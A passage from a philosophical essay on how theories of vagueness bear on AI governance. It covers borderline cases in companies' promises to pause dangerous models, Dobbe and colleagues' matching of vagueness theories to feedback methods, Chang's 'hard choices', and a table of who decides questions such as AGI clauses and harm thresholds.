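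Sarah Moss disputes this in *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*. She argues that no basic rules of rationality link what a person does at different times, and she objects to Williams's theory. If she is right, the fact that the company made a ruling last year does not by itself bind it now. It would need a present reason to be consistent, such as a published policy that people now rely on.

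Williams also thinks that a neutral observer can't accuse the company of breaking its promise, because that would mean taking a side on the borderline question. But the observer can point out that the company's way of deciding could as easily have produced the opposite answer, and that this is a bad way to make decisions about public safety. Williams thinks that conscientious people avoid being in this position when they can. Someone who has promised a bower bird something blue, and has a blue spoon and a greenish-blue fork, should bring the spoon. Pausing is like bringing the spoon, because it clearly keeps the promise.

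This is a good argument as long as the promise is the only thing at stake. If a pause would also delay a medical tool that patients are waiting for, neither option is clearly right, and the company again has to decide.

A better-drafted promise would avoid most of this. "We will pause unless the model clearly lacks catastrophic capability" requires a pause in every borderline case, whichever theory is true, and makes the company prove that it may continue. This wording would lead to more pauses, including some for models that never become dangerous. "Clearly" is vague too, but the company would have to pause while it argued about whether the model clearly lacked the capability.

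### Do styles of AI governance follow theories of vagueness?

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, claim that different approaches to AI safety rest on different views of vagueness. They match three views with three ways of getting feedback on an AI system:

| View of vagueness | Standard | Favoured feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism: there is a sharp boundary, though people may not know it | There is always a right choice, but decision-makers lack information | Learning people's preferences from their behaviour |
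| Ontic incomparabilism: even complete knowledge would not favour one boundary over another | Human values are many, with no common measure | Refusal, meaning that people reject a system outright |
| Semantic indeterminism: a concept is as definite as a community's agreement on it | Meanings are fuzzy and differ between communities | Checking that outcomes are fair across groups |

Dobbe and colleagues think each of these is only a partial answer. They want developers to set up channels through which the people affected can dissent, and to deliberate about safety throughout a system's life.

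The general idea has some merit, since people who believe a question has an answer will want to collect data, and people who don't will want a fair way to choose. But the details of the match are doubtful. Williamson thinks nobody can find the epistemicist's boundary, whereas Dobbe and colleagues write that more information may help reveal it, which is closer to Kerr and Scharp's version of epistemicism. An epistemicist who follows Williamson might well prefer refusal, since watching people's behaviour would never show where the danger begins.

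The table has no row for supervaluationism, the theory most people would expect. Semantic indeterminism, on which Persians and Romans may draw the line for "heap" in different places, is nearer to contextualism, and its standard of "fuzziness" takes its name from degree theory. Dobbe and colleagues also don't show that designers of preference-learning systems hold a view about heaps, since an engineer may collect preference data because it is cheap.

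They take the phrase "hard choices" from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who applies it to options that differ greatly in kind but are similar in importance. Williams reports an argument of hers that helps with "catastrophe". If someone can't decide between giving to an arts charity and a homeless charity, adding a penny to one gift doesn't make the choice easy. If the two gifts were exactly equal in expected value, the extra penny would make it easy. Similarly, someone who can't say whether a flood that kills 300 people is worse than the ruin of a fishing coast still couldn't say after learning that the flood killed 301. This suggests that the difficulty is not ordinary uncertainty about a hidden ranking. Chang thinks it isn't vagueness either, while Williams thinks the ranking is indeterminate.

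### Sorting the eight cases

How much the theory matters depends more on who has to decide, whether they need a date, and what follows from the answer than on the word in dispute.

| Case | Who decides | Does it need a date? | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series of models | Nobody | No | Nothing directly |
| Claim that AGI has arrived | Each speaker | No | Reputation and sales |
| AGI clause | OpenAI, later with a panel | Yes | Billions of dollars |
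| Percentage score | Graders, for the score only | No | Nothing directly |
| Moving standards | Nobody | Only for the standard | Nothing directly |
| Harm thresholds | Legislators, then officials and courts | Yes, to start the reporting deadline | Legal duties and fines |
| Forecasting questions | Site staff, named experts or a vote | Yes | Scores, sometimes money |
| Ownerless markets | Moderators | Yes | Play money |

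When nobody decides the question, people can hold different theories indefinitely without any practical problem. The harm thresholds have serious consequences, but legislators have stipulated most of the answer, so a theory could matter only for the phrases they left undefined. A theory could matter more for the AGI clause, the forecasting questions and the ownerless markets, because somebody must answer and the rules for borderline cases are missing or secret.

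No theory supplies a usable date in these cases. Money will change hands on the date of somebody's ruling, whatever the truth about AGI.

It also matters whether the parties can divide what is at stake. Where they can, as with market payouts or a revenue share, a degree theorist's advice is useful even to people who doubt that truth comes in degrees. But a duty to report is all or nothing, and a company that could slow its work on a dangerous model has promised to pause it. In those cases somebody has to decide beforehand which side gets the benefit of the doubt.
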